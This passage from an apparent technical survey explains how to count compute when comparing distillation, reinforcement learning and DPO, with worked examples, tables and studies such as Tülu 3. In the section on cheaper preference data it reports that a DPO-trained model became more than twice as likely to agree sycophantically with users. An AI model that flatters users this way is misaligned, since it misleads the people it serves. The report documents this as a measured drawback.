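With fewer than five students, the team would have used less compute without the auxiliary model, and from the sixth onwards it uses less with it. This holds only if the saving per student is counted after subtracting the compute for the auxiliary model's passes, and if the students are as good as the ones the team would otherwise have trained. If there is no saving per student, reusing the model for more students doesn't help.

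### Break-even points in practice

In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Katherine Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the quantities in this calculation in energy instead of FLOPs. They fine-tuned students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters in three ways. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on an existing dataset. In the second method, a 32-billion-parameter teacher stored its probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, and the student learned to match them. In the third, the teacher wrote new responses and the student trained on those.

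The teacher's work took about 11 kWh whatever the size of the student. With stored probabilities, distilling a single student therefore used more energy than the alternative: 16.9 kWh against 7.0 for the smallest model, and 28.4 against 19.5 for the middle one. But the distilled students stopped improving sooner and so needed less training, which saved energy. The table gives the number of students needed to offset the teacher's energy, calculated as that energy divided by the saving per student, rounded up. Quality is the average fraction of the teacher's benchmark scores that a student reached.

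| Student and method | Teacher's work (kWh) | Saving per student (kWh) | Students to break even | Quality, baseline / distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, stored probabilities | 11.0 | 1.10 | 10 | 0.69 / 0.70 |
| 1B, teacher-written text | 10.6 | 0.95 | 12 | 0.69 / 0.71 |
| 7B, stored probabilities | 11.0 | 2.10 | 6 | 0.90 / 0.78 |
| 7B, teacher-written text | 10.6 | 1.85 | 6 | 0.90 / 0.79 |
| 13B, stored probabilities | 11.0 | 3.10 | 4 | 0.99 / 0.82 |
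| 13B, teacher-written text | 10.6 | 4.50 | 3 | 0.99 / 0.85 |

(Lambert and Luccioni print "23" as the threshold in the last row. Their own measurements give 2.4, so this is presumably "2–3" with the dash missing.)

Lambert and Luccioni conclude that enough reuse can reverse the ranking. This is right for energy, but the larger students, which break even soonest, are clearly worse than the baseline, so a laboratory would be saving energy on worse models. Only the smallest students are about as good as the baseline, and they need ten or more runs to make up for the energy the teacher uses. None of these figures includes training the teacher. They recommend reporting the energy of both the student and the whole pipeline, along with the assumed amount of reuse, so that readers can recalculate the result for other amounts.

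### Apple's "Distillation Scaling Laws"

The most thorough study of when a teacher is worth its compute concerns pretraining. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In ordinary (supervised) pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in the text. The students also read real text, but learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The researchers measured quality by cross-entropy on held-out text, which is the average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, so lower values are better.

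One set of experiments distilled six teachers into students of many sizes under fixed compute budgets. A second kept the student fixed and varied the teacher's size and training data, and a third paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. Busbridge and colleagues then fitted a formula to the results:

student's cross-entropy = teacher's cross-entropy + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g depends on the teacher's cross-entropy and on how that compares with the cross-entropy the student could have reached by supervised training. The formula predicts cross-entropy to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. A better teacher helps up to a point, but one that is much too strong for the student makes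 the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

To find out whether distillation saves compute, they needed a cost equation. With S and T for the sizes of student and teacher, and the 2N rule for a forward pass, it is

FLOPs = 6S × (student's tokens) + a × 2T × (student's tokens) + b × 6T × (teacher's tokens).

The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's passes over the student's data, and the third is the teacher's own training. The switch a is 1 if the comparison includes the second term and 0 if it doesn't, and b does the same for the third. Busbridge and colleagues use only 0 and 1, but setting b to 1/k would spread the teacher's training over k students, as in the formula for cost per student. They also replace 2N with a more exact expression, because attention takes a noticeable share of the compute in small models.

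The two switches give four scenarios. The last column of the table uses invented numbers: a student with 1 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 60 billion tokens.

| Scenario | a | b | When it applies | Example (EFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0 | 0 | The teacher exists and someone has stored its probabilities | 600 |
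| Teacher inference | 1 | 0 | The teacher exists, or has other uses, but must still process the student's data | 1,200 |
| Teacher pretraining | 0 | 1 | The team trains a teacher and stores its probabilities for many students | 1,680 |
| Teacher pretraining and inference | 1 | 1 | The team trains a teacher for one student | 2,280 |

The same student requires nearly four times as much compute in the last scenario as in the first. For each scenario, Busbridge and colleagues used the fitted formula to find the best way to divide a given compute budget, then compared the resulting student with a supervised model of the same size and total compute.

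If the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted, distillation outperforms supervised training at modest compute budgets. Supervised training catches up once the budget is large enough, and larger students need a larger budget before this happens. A model learning from real text can keep improving until its size limits it, whereas a student is also limited by its teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher's training counts toward the student's compute, supervised training gives a lower cross-entropy than distillation at every student size they considered, until the two become about equal at very large budgets. They think they should have expected this, because otherwise training a teacher first would beat learning from the data itself with the same compute. They advise training the model directly when there is no existing teacher and only one model is needed. Distillation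 may still be worthwhile for a team that wants a family of students or will also use the teacher as a product.

The "teacher pretraining" scenario assumes that many students will use the stored probabilities, but it counts the teacher's whole training against one of them. The loss in that scenario therefore shouldn't discourage anyone who does have many students, and they should use a fraction for b.

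The choice of boundary also affects which teacher is best to train, so a team that leaves out part of the compute can choose the wrong teacher as well as get the wrong total. If only the teacher's passes count, the best teacher is a small one trained on as many tokens as possible. In the calculation, the number of tokens rose to the upper limit the researchers had set. If only the teacher's training counts, the best teacher has the ordinary balance of size and data that gives the lowest cross-entropy for its training budget. If both count and the budget is large, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

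The evidence has some limits. The results for budgets of 10^25 FLOPs and more are extrapolations, since training the study's largest model on its largest token budget would take under 4 × 10^22 FLOPs. The models scored close to chance on harder tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The students were also trained only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the true next token, although a check found that this gave results similar to the best mixture of the two.

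Lu and Liu question that last choice in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026). They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers and found that mixing the two targets generally worked better than using the teacher's probabilities alone. With a good mixture, even a teacher of the same size and training as the student reduced perplexity (a measure based on cross-entropy) by 1.0% on text like the training data.

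This doesn't contradict Apple's result, because Lu and Liu fixed the student's tokens and not the total compute. Training the equal-sized teacher doubles the compute, and its passes over the student's data add another third of a training run, for a total of 2.3 times the compute of the student alone. The same paper includes an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes only twice the compute. Its perplexity was 11.2, compared with 12.2 at 50 billion tokens, an improvement of about 8%. So if all of the teacher's compute is counted against one student, spending that compute on more data is still far better, at least while more data is available.

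### What carries over to alignment

The cost equation needs only small changes. In on-policy distillation, the student's term is 10S per token instead of 6S, and the switch a is always 1 because every run generates new rollouts. This rules out the best case, so someone who already owns a teacher is in the "teacher inference" scenario. Distillation from teacher-written text can still reach the best case if the text already exists. Busbridge and colleagues didn't test that kind of distillation. They expect their broader findings to apply to it but can't be sure.

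The rule against training a teacher for only one student is less reliable in alignment than in pretraining. In pretraining, the alternative to a teacher is real text, which supplies a target for every token. Reinforcement learning has to find good responses by trial and error, and using a second model may take less compute. Two results go against the rule, even counting the compute used to train the teachers by reinforcement learning. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, did the reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferred its effect to a 7-billion-parameter model. This took less compute and gave higher accuracy than the same number of reinforcement learning steps on the larger model. (The paper's headline figure for a different student, four hours on eight GPUs, excludes the teacher's training.)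 Liu and colleagues trained separate specialists in mathematics and programming, merged them by distillation, and matched joint training on both subjects with 42% fewer FLOPs.

In both cases the teachers reduced the total compute, either because a small model explored for a large one or because specialists learned separately what was harder to learn together. The single mathematics specialist that Liu and colleagues distilled back into its own base model provided neither saving, so distilling it only added compute.

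## Choosing a unit and setting equal budgets

After deciding which costs to count, a team comparing two methods has to choose a unit, and the choice can change which method looks better. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared model architectures in *The Efficiency Misnomer* and concluded that no single measure of cost was enough. Among image classifiers, the EfficientNet family was among the best in accuracy for a given number of FLOPs, but the Swin Transformer family was the most accurate at a given speed. Splitting a model's weight matrices into smaller factors can cut its FLOPs by 75% and still make it slower, because GPUs handle one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

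### What each unit measures

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Arithmetic by all the models | Memory traffic, waiting, quality of the software |
| GPU-hours | Time on each processor, added up | Differences between types of processor |
| Wall-clock time | Time from start to finish | How many processors the team used |
| Money | What the team paid | Why the price was what it was |
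| Gradient steps | Updates to the policy | Batch size, response length, auxiliary models |
| Samples | Prompts or responses | Response length, size of the models |

FLOPs depend only on the models and the text, so a reader can recalculate them without knowing the hardware. However, *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that FLOPs have no universal definition. Some papers count a multiplication and its accompanying addition as one operation instead of two, which halves the total. Training time follows cost more closely, since the price of renting hardware is proportional to the time used.

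Wall-clock time also depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel. Besta and colleagues distinguish a computation's work, the total number of operations, from its depth, the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Extra GPUs can share the work but can't reduce the depth, so a response of 28,000 tokens normally takes 28,000 sequential generation steps, however many GPUs the team has.

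Speculative decoding shortens this chain. A fast draft model proposes several tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones that pass the check. The drafting and the rejected tokens add FLOPs, but *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the technique to cut the total time of reinforcement learning by up to 15.6% with no loss of quality. Its draft model, a compressed copy of the policy, is an auxiliary model that increases the FLOPs used in training but reduces the GPU-hours.

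Gradient steps and samples are the easiest units to count but the least reliable measures of compute. Dehghani and colleagues note that some optimisers look several steps ahead within each step, so a step can contain almost any amount of work. The compute per sample also varies widely. *CTRL* (2026) reports two settings with 128 responses per training step, and the one in which the model reasoned at length before answering produced twelve times as many tokens as the other.

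The same change can look large or small depending on the unit. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) adds a decoding operation to the training of a network that predicts how an environment will develop. This increases decoder passes by 40%, FLOPs by 12.6% and wall-clock time by 5–10%.

### Why generation takes more time than its FLOPs suggest

Equal FLOPs can take very unequal numbers of GPU-hours, mainly because generating text makes poor use of a GPU. For every pass, the GPU has to load the model's parameters from memory. Training and scoring apply them to thousands of tokens at once, whereas generation produces only one token per response before it has to load them again. Kim and colleagues approximate the time for a pass as the longer of the two operations:

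time ≈ max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, FLOPs / arithmetic speed)

Suppose a GPU performs 10^15 FLOPs per second and reads 3.2 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each, takes 5 milliseconds to load. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.016 milliseconds. With one response in progress, the GPU uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and it would need roughly 300 responses in progress to use all of it. (This ignores the stored results for earlier tokens, which the GPU also has to load.)

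In reinforcement learning, batches of responses often start large but shrink as the shorter responses finish. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics run in which the median response had 6,000 tokens and the longest had 28,000. Some GPUs sat idle while others finished the last few responses. Across four combinations of task and hardware, idle GPUs and small batches together wasted 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. The paper's system gathers the unfinished responses on fewer GPUs and uses the rest to start training on the finished ones, which made the same training up to 1.36 times as fast. One method could appear to need a quarter fewer GPU-hours than another only because it ran on better software, so both should run on the same system.

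In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) timed a synchronous system, in which each update waits for all the responses. Over the first 60 steps, generation took 49% of the time with ordinary responses and 58% with long chains of reasoning. They cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and Kim and colleagues measured nearly 70%.

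Generation accounts for only 2N of GRPO's 10N FLOPs, or 20%. If that count applies to the run in which generation took 49% of the time, each FLOP of generation took at least 3.8 times as long as a FLOP elsewhere in the step. For the run in which generation took 58% of the time, the factor is 5.5.

The choice between FLOPs and GPU time affects how much compute an auxiliary model appears to add. GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter policy uses 40 billion FLOPs per token, 8 billion of them for generation. Suppose generation takes four times as long per FLOP as everything else. An 8-billion-parameter teacher that reads every rollout adds 16 billion FLOPs per token, which is 40% more FLOPs but only 25% more GPU time. If a judge used the same 16 billion FLOPs to write verdicts, GPU time would double. Counting FLOPs instead of GPU time therefore makes the relative increase in compute look larger for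 auxiliary models that read and smaller for those that write.

Converting FLOPs into GPU-hours requires the hardware's peak speed and the run's utilization, the fraction of that speed it achieved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for steady pretraining, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts, on GPUs with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOPs per second. At 18%, the 10.1 EFLOP GRPO run at Salesforce would take 6.9 GPU-hours on this hardware, compared with 1.2 at peak speed. The real figure would probably be higher, because GRPO also involves generation, which tends to have lower utilization than pretraining.

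Calculating FLOPs from logged utilization can leave out the auxiliary models. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates them this way, using software that logs utilization only for the policy's updates, and says that its totals exclude generation and the reference model. In a GRPO run that takes 12N FLOPs per token, the updates account for only half. The utilization figure in *ThunderSync* (2026) can't be converted into a full total either, because its elapsed time includes generation and the teacher's scoring but the calculation leaves out their FLOPs and GPUs.

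### Closed teachers and judges

Measuring budgets in money lets a comparison add the fees for a closed teacher or judge to the cost of the GPUs. Suppose a judge reads 200 million tokens at $1 per million and writes 20 million at $5 per million, and training the policy takes 100 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. The judge costs $300 and the training costs $250, so the judge accounts for more than half of the spending.

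Prices are a poor guide to FLOPs because they include the provider's profit margin and any discounts, and they can change. The report should give the exact model version, the date, the price, and the numbers of tokens read and written, including any hidden reasoning tokens that were billed. Readers can then recalculate the cost at later prices or with a different judge.

For a comparison in FLOPs, the team can only estimate a range, so it helps to calculate how large the closed model would have to be to change the conclusion. The judge in the example processed 220 million tokens. Suppose the method that uses it needs 3 EFLOP less than its rival before counting the judge. The two methods are equal when

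2 × (judge's active parameters) × 220 million = 3 × 10^18,

which gives 6.8 billion active parameters. If the judge is almost certainly larger than this, the method uses more compute than its rival, and nobody needs to know the exact size. If the plausible sizes lie on both sides of the threshold, the comparison is undecided and the report should say so.

### Setting equal budgets

A matched comparison gives both methods the same total budget, counted within the same boundary.

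1. Fix the boundary and the main unit before looking at results. FLOPs suit comparisons between laboratories, and GPU-hours or money suit a team's own decision.

2. Add up everything the method with auxiliary models uses, and give the other method the same amount. Suppose a team distils an 8-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student over 50 million tokens. At 56 billion FLOPs per token, this takes 2.8 EFLOP, which would pay for 70 million tokens of GRPO at 40 billion each. If the boundary includes 4 EFLOP for training the teacher, GRPO should get 170 million tokens.

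3. Let the cheaper method use the extra budget well, for example on new prompts or more responses per prompt. Repeating a small dataset many times may achieve little. Changing the size of the model can also spoil a comparison. Dehghani and colleagues describe one that equalised compute by shrinking the baseline to 20 million parameters, against 425 million for the new model.

4. Plot quality against cumulative cost at several budgets. If the boundary includes the teacher's training, the student's curve starts at that cost instead of at zero. Each budget needs its own run with its own learning-rate schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is usually worse than the end of a run planned to stop there.

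5. Tune both methods equally, with the same compute for the search.

6. Repeat the calculation with other boundaries and report whether the ranking changes.

Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the cost of reaching a chosen quality, which a reader can find on such a plot by drawing a horizontal line at that quality. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 report reducing both the cost of running a given set of rollouts and the amount of rollout work needed for learning. It is hard to tell how much most of the others would reduce the total cost of reaching that quality.

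The whole curve matters because a method that reaches one score in half the time may never reach a slightly higher one. Dehghani and colleagues show that lowering one image classifier's learning rate early gave better results at first but much worse results in the end. They also reject the common claim that one method is almost as good as another with a fraction of the compute, because the other method might reach the same quality with just as little compute if someone tuned it for that.

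*Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) shows why the last step is worthwhile. Its method trains a diffusion language model partly on rollouts that another model prepares beforehand. The reinforcement learning took less time than the baseline's on all three tasks. When the time to prepare the rollouts was included, the method was still faster on two tasks but slower on Sudoku.

### Two comparisons that count the teacher

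Two 2026 papers on topics other than alignment show how to run such a comparison. Tirosh, Amos and Geva's *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* introduces LIFT, a transformer in which each position receives a summary of the model's previous prediction as well as the previous token. During most of training, a frozen teacher of the same size supplies the summaries, so the model can process all positions at once.

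The teacher's passes add a third to the compute for training the model, and LIFT's other additions add about 10%, so LIFT needs roughly 1.43 times the compute of an ordinary transformer for the same number of tokens. Tirosh and colleagues therefore trained one set of ordinary transformers on the same number of tokens as LIFT and another set on 1.42 to 1.44 times as many. (They had run the teacher by mistake during the last tenth of training, when LIFT no longer uses it. They counted those passes too, which gave the baselines about 2.5% more tokens than necessary.)

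They also distilled the teacher into a model without the new connections. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity (lower is better) was 18.81 for LIFT and 19.40 for the distilled model.

| What counts toward the method | Ordinary transformer's tokens | Ordinary transformer's perplexity | LIFT | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens only | 107 billion | 19.79 | Better | Better |
| Also the teacher's passes and LIFT's other additions | 152 billion | 19.17 | Better | Worse |
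| Also the teacher's training | 222 billion | 18.62 | Worse | Worse |

The paper does not make the comparison in the last row. The teacher was an ordinary transformer trained on 222 billion tokens, and its perplexity was lower than LIFT's. Training the teacher and then LIFT takes as much compute as ordinary training on 374 billion tokens, so a team that had to train the teacher could have used it instead of training LIFT. LIFT makes more sense for a team that can download a teacher, the situation Tirosh and colleagues have in mind. LIFT worked about as well with a teacher of the same size trained on 4 trillion tokens.

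The distilled model had worse perplexity than the transformer with the larger budget at all three sizes tested. The comparison slightly overstates distillation's weakness, because that budget also covered LIFT's additions and was about 7% more than distillation needs. At the two larger sizes, the distilled model matched or beat that transformer on the benchmark averages. The choice of quality measure can therefore change the ranking even when budgets are equal.

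In a second experiment with smaller models, matching compute changed the results more. After 10 billion tokens, LIFT had a perplexity of 19.4, compared with 20.3 for an ordinary transformer, but with equal FLOPs both reached 18.0. A rival design that refines its predictions over many passes also beat the ordinary transformer after the same number of tokens, reaching 19.9. But it used 2.3 times the compute, and the ordinary transformer did much better with that budget.

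The image-generation example comes from *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a method that trains an image generator in two stages. The generator first learns to reconstruct heavily corrupted images, then to turn pure noise into realistic ones. Li and colleagues added a teacher to the first stage. The teacher is a frozen image-recognition network, and the generator learns to match its internal features.

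The teacher processes every training image, which takes 162 billion FLOPs per image. This adds 43% to the compute of each first-stage update for a generator with 115 million parameters, and 19% for one with 405 million. Over both stages, the teacher adds between 4% and 29% for the smaller generator, depending on the length of the first stage, and 14% for the larger one. Li and colleagues plot quality against total compute, including the teacher's passes.

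Their closest match compares 80 first-stage epochs (passes over the dataset) with the teacher to 120 without it. The version with the teacher took 102.3 EFLOP in total, 2.5% less than the 105.0 for the version without. It also had a slightly better FID, a standard measure of image quality for which lower is better, at 1.404 compared with 1.415. That difference is no larger than the variation they report between random seeds. The advantage was clearer on a broader measure that averages distances in five feature spaces, at 11.24 compared with 11.82. One of the five spaces belongs to the teacher, but in longer runs the advantage remained after they removed that space from the average.

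Neither total includes the compute used to train the teacher, a general-purpose network that anyone can download. The paper also reports that the variant with the best FID among its smaller generators takes 2.8 times the baseline's compute.

### Tuning and failed runs

A poor baseline can distort a comparison more than a mistake in counting compute. Several papers had reported that mixing supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning works better than doing one after the other. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the fine-tuned baselines. The more serious bug discarded most of the data in each update. Fixing both raised the average score of fine-tuning alone from 48.3 to 54.0.

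Another of these papers had used poor settings for its baseline, including a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. With better settings, the new method's lead over fine-tuning fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. After these corrections, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning beat every mixed method Limozin and colleagues evaluated on mathematics by at least 3.8 points. It still beat them when the reinforcement learning was cut from 500 steps to 50, and it used fewer FLOPs than they did. Limozin and colleagues confirmed the corrected baseline by training it in a second software framework, which other teams could also do.

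If the claim is about compute, the methods should get equal compute for tuning, not an equal number of trials. Suppose one run takes 1 EFLOP with the first method and 4 with the second. Ten trials each would give the first method 10 EFLOP of tuning and the second 40. With 20 EFLOP each, the first method gets 20 trials and the second gets 5. Runs from the new method's development also count as tuning, because its developers used them to find settings that work.

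The report should list the search separately from the final run. Someone who copies the published settings needs only the final run, while someone with a different base model may have to search again. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* reports both. One run in its main configuration took about half an hour on one GPU, but the planned experiment had 90 runs and took roughly 29 GPU-hours, including evaluation. The whole project cost about $155, including an interrupted attempt whose results the paper doesn't use.

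How to count a failed run depends on why it failed. If the method is unstable, the compute used in failed runs should count toward the method's total. If one run in three fails and the team can only tell at the end, it needs 1.5 runs on average for each success, so the compute for a single successful run should be multiplied by 1.5. A hardware fault could interrupt any method, so the lost compute time belongs in the team's total but not in the comparison between methods. The same rules apply to failed attempts at training a teacher or reward model, which count toward the compute used to build that model.

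## Comparing reinforcement learning with direct preference methods

DPO is known for using much less compute than PPO, which is true of the training loop. DPO takes 8N FLOPs per token and needs no rollouts, whereas PPO takes 22N when its auxiliary models are as large as the policy. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert's textbook chapter on these methods, credits DPO with letting far more people experiment with aligning language models, partly because it uses less compute. But both methods usually learn from the same preference pairs, DPO directly and PPO through a reward model. Producing those pairs can take several times as much compute as the DPO run itself.

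### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has 60,000 prompts for aligning a policy. The policy and its reward, value and reference models have 8 billion parameters each. Another model of the same size writes four 500-token responses to each prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter judge reads all four. The team pairs the best response with one of the others.

For DPO, the team trains on the pairs once, for a total of 60 million tokens. For PPO, it first trains the reward model on the same pairs. It then generates one new rollout per prompt in each of four passes through the prompts, for a total of 120 million tokens. The example leaves out the prompts, the judge's instructions and the text of its verdicts.

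| Item | Calculation | DPO (EFLOP) | PPO (EFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop, DPO | 60 million tokens × 8 × 8 billion | 3.8 | – |
| Training loop, PPO | 120 million tokens × 22 × 8 billion | – | 21.1 |
| Writing the responses | 120 million tokens × 2 × 8 billion | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Grading them | 120 million tokens × 2 × 70 billion | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Training the reward model | 60 million tokens × 6 × 8 billion | – | 2.9 |
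| **Full cost** | | **22.6** | **42.7** |

PPO's training loop takes 5.5 times as much compute as DPO's, but its total compute is only 1.9 times as high. The absolute gap still grows, from 17.3 to 20.2 EFLOP, because the total includes PPO's reward model. For a team with a fixed budget, the gap is more useful than the ratio people usually quote, which depends heavily on which steps are counted.

It also depends on how long PPO runs. The 5.5 is 2.75, from the coefficients, times 2, from the number of tokens. If the team went through the prompts once instead of four times, PPO's loop would take 5.3 EFLOP, only 1.4 times DPO's, and its full compute would be 1.2 times DPO's.

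PPO's loop compares worse in GPU time than in FLOPs because generation is slow. If generation takes four times as long per FLOP as everything else, the ratio between the loops rises from 5.5 to 7. The ratio between the totals stays at 1.9 because generating the responses for the preference data is also slow.

### Human labels, reused data and smaller judges

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else in the example.

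| Situation | DPO (EFLOP) | PPO (EFLOP) | PPO / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 22.6 | 42.7 | 1.9 |
| People label the pairs | 5.8 | 25.9 | 4.5 |
| The preference dataset already exists | 3.8 | 24.0 | 6.3 |
| The judge has 8 billion parameters | 7.7 | 27.8 | 3.6 |
| The judge reads each response four times | 73.0 | 93.1 | 1.3 |
| Ten training runs share the data and the reward model | 57.1 | 232.8 | 4.1 |
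| PPO uses a downloaded reward model, DPO needs new pairs | 22.6 | 21.1 | 0.9 |

The ranking reverses in the last row. PPO needs preference pairs only to train its reward model, so a team that can download a suitable reward model needs no pairs. DPO would then take slightly more compute than PPO, unless the team could also download suitable pairs.

FLOPs are not a sensible unit of cost when humans provide the labels. Sarr (2025), in the blog post *The Economics of Alignment*, puts the price of a human-labelled pair at $0.30 to $0.67, so 60,000 pairs would cost between $18,000 and $40,000. The 16.8 EFLOP of grading that they replace would cost about $86 at the GPU speed and price that Sarr assumes. Switching to human labels therefore cuts DPO's total in the table by three quarters but raises the team's spending by a factor of more than 100. In dollars, the choice between DPO and PPO would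 hardly matter, because the labels would cost far more than either training run.

Sarr concludes that human labels cost at least 11 times as much as model-written preference data. The calculation compares $280 for 10,906 synthetic pairs with $3,272 for the same number of human ones. But the $280 includes supervised fine-tuning and a DPO run, which a team using human labels would also need. Writing and judging the synthetic pairs cost only $144, and the $3,272 for human labels is about 23 times that.

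*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on a family of openly documented models, provides some evidence on how small the judge can be. The developers had five judges grade the same responses to 10,000 prompts, then trained a model with DPO on each set of grades. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as the judge, 57.2 with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 56.6 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Using the smaller Llama instead of the larger one cuts the FLOPs for grading by 83% and lowers the average score by 0.6 points. That loss is small, but it is twice the 0.3-point spread the developers saw between random seeds when fine-tuning their 8-billion-parameter model.

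### The Tülu 3 pipeline

Tülu 3 is a useful example because its developers published most of the recipe. For each prompt, they generated responses from four models picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers paired the response with the highest average, as the preferred one, with a random lower-rated response. For some prompts, one of the responses came from the model they were about to train. The final datasets had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

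DPO on the smaller model took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours, which costs $240 at $3 per GPU-hour. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the GPT-4o ratings at about $10,000, so grading the data cost roughly 40 times as much as training on it. The DPO run for the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,216 GPU-hours, or about $3,650 at the same rate, and the ratings cost nearly three times even that.

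The developers later applied the recipe to a model with 405 billion parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated the compute for its DPO step as

8 × 150 million tokens × 405 billion parameters ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOPs,

or about 500 EFLOP. The 8 is DPO's usual coefficient. Erben and colleagues leave out the writing and the grading because other developers could reuse the resulting data. They include the reference model's log-probabilities, which are of no use for training any other model.

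They give no source for the 150 million tokens, and the figure looks low. If the dataset was about as large as the one for the 70-billion-parameter model, each pair would average only 450 tokens, including two copies of the prompt. If every sequence had reached the developers' limit for the smaller models, 2,048 tokens, the DPO step would have taken about 4,400 EFLOP, nine times the estimate. Both compute figures are tiny compared with the 4 × 10^25 FLOPs that Erben and colleagues give for the model's original training.

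How much the missing parts would add depends mostly on the size of the policy. For responses of equal length, DPO on one pair takes 16N FLOPs per token of response length, since it trains on two responses at 8N each. A judge with P active parameters that reads all four candidates r times takes 8Pr. Grading therefore takes more compute than the DPO step when

P > 2N/r.

Tülu 3 has a separate prompt template for each of the four qualities, so r was probably 4. For the 405-billion-parameter policy, grading would take more compute than the DPO step if GPT-4o had more than about 200 billion active parameters. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's size, so it's unclear which step took more. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the threshold is 4 billion, and GPT-4o is almost certainly larger than that.

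The compute for writing responses follows the same pattern. If the models in the pool averaged 70 billion parameters, writing four responses would add 9% to the compute of the DPO step for the largest policy. For the smallest policy, it would take more than four times as much compute as the DPO step. Erben and colleagues' sum is therefore a passable order-of-magnitude estimate for the model they chose, but the same method would miss most of the compute for a small one.

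After DPO, the Tülu 3 developers trained the models further with PPO, using programs that check mathematical answers and compliance with formatting instructions. These programs replaced the reward model as the source of scores, but the developers still used a reward model as the starting point for PPO's value model. The compute total for this stage should therefore include training that reward model, even though it scored no responses during the stage.

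### Making preference data with less compute

Geng and colleagues tested whether the expensive part of the pipeline was necessary. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and 8-billion-parameter starting model, but had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write every better response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write every worse response. Instead of using a judge, they assumed the larger model's response was better. This cut the FLOPs for generating the data to about 6% of the original and eliminated the $10,000 cost of GPT-4o.

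The resulting model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 model after DPO. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. They think DPO learns from the difference between the two responses, so the better one doesn't have to be very good. The gains stopped growing once the difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's responses over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made the model worse than it was before DPO.

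In the worked example, generating one response from each of two such small models would take 0.3 EFLOP, instead of 18.7 for writing and grading. This would reduce the full compute to 4.1 EFLOP for DPO and 24.3 for PPO, a ratio of 5.9. The usual claim about DPO is then roughly right even when all the compute is counted, provided that a reward model can learn from such pairs as well as DPO does.

The method spread quickly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the successor model Olmo 3 used 125,000 pairs made this way from a large and a small Qwen model, and another 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 models. It also reports a drawback that Geng and colleagues' main benchmarks wouldn't measure. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely as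 before to agree sycophantically with users. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the pairs made without a judge. Equal benchmark averages therefore aren't enough to show that data that takes less compute to produce is as good for alignment.

### Online and iterative DPO

A fixed dataset limits what DPO can learn, because the policy gets no feedback on its own new responses. Besta and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since DPO has a simpler training loop but can't directly explore behaviour outside the dataset. Several variants address the problem by generating new preference pairs during training.

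*Ultra-DPO* (2026) defines online DPO as a method in which the current policy generates two responses to a prompt and a judge labels the better one. In iterative DPO, the team trains on a whole dataset, uses the improved policy to generate the next one, and trains again. Both methods bring back the generator and scorer that ordinary DPO removed from the training loop. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that using a judge frequently during training can significantly raise compute and labelling costs.

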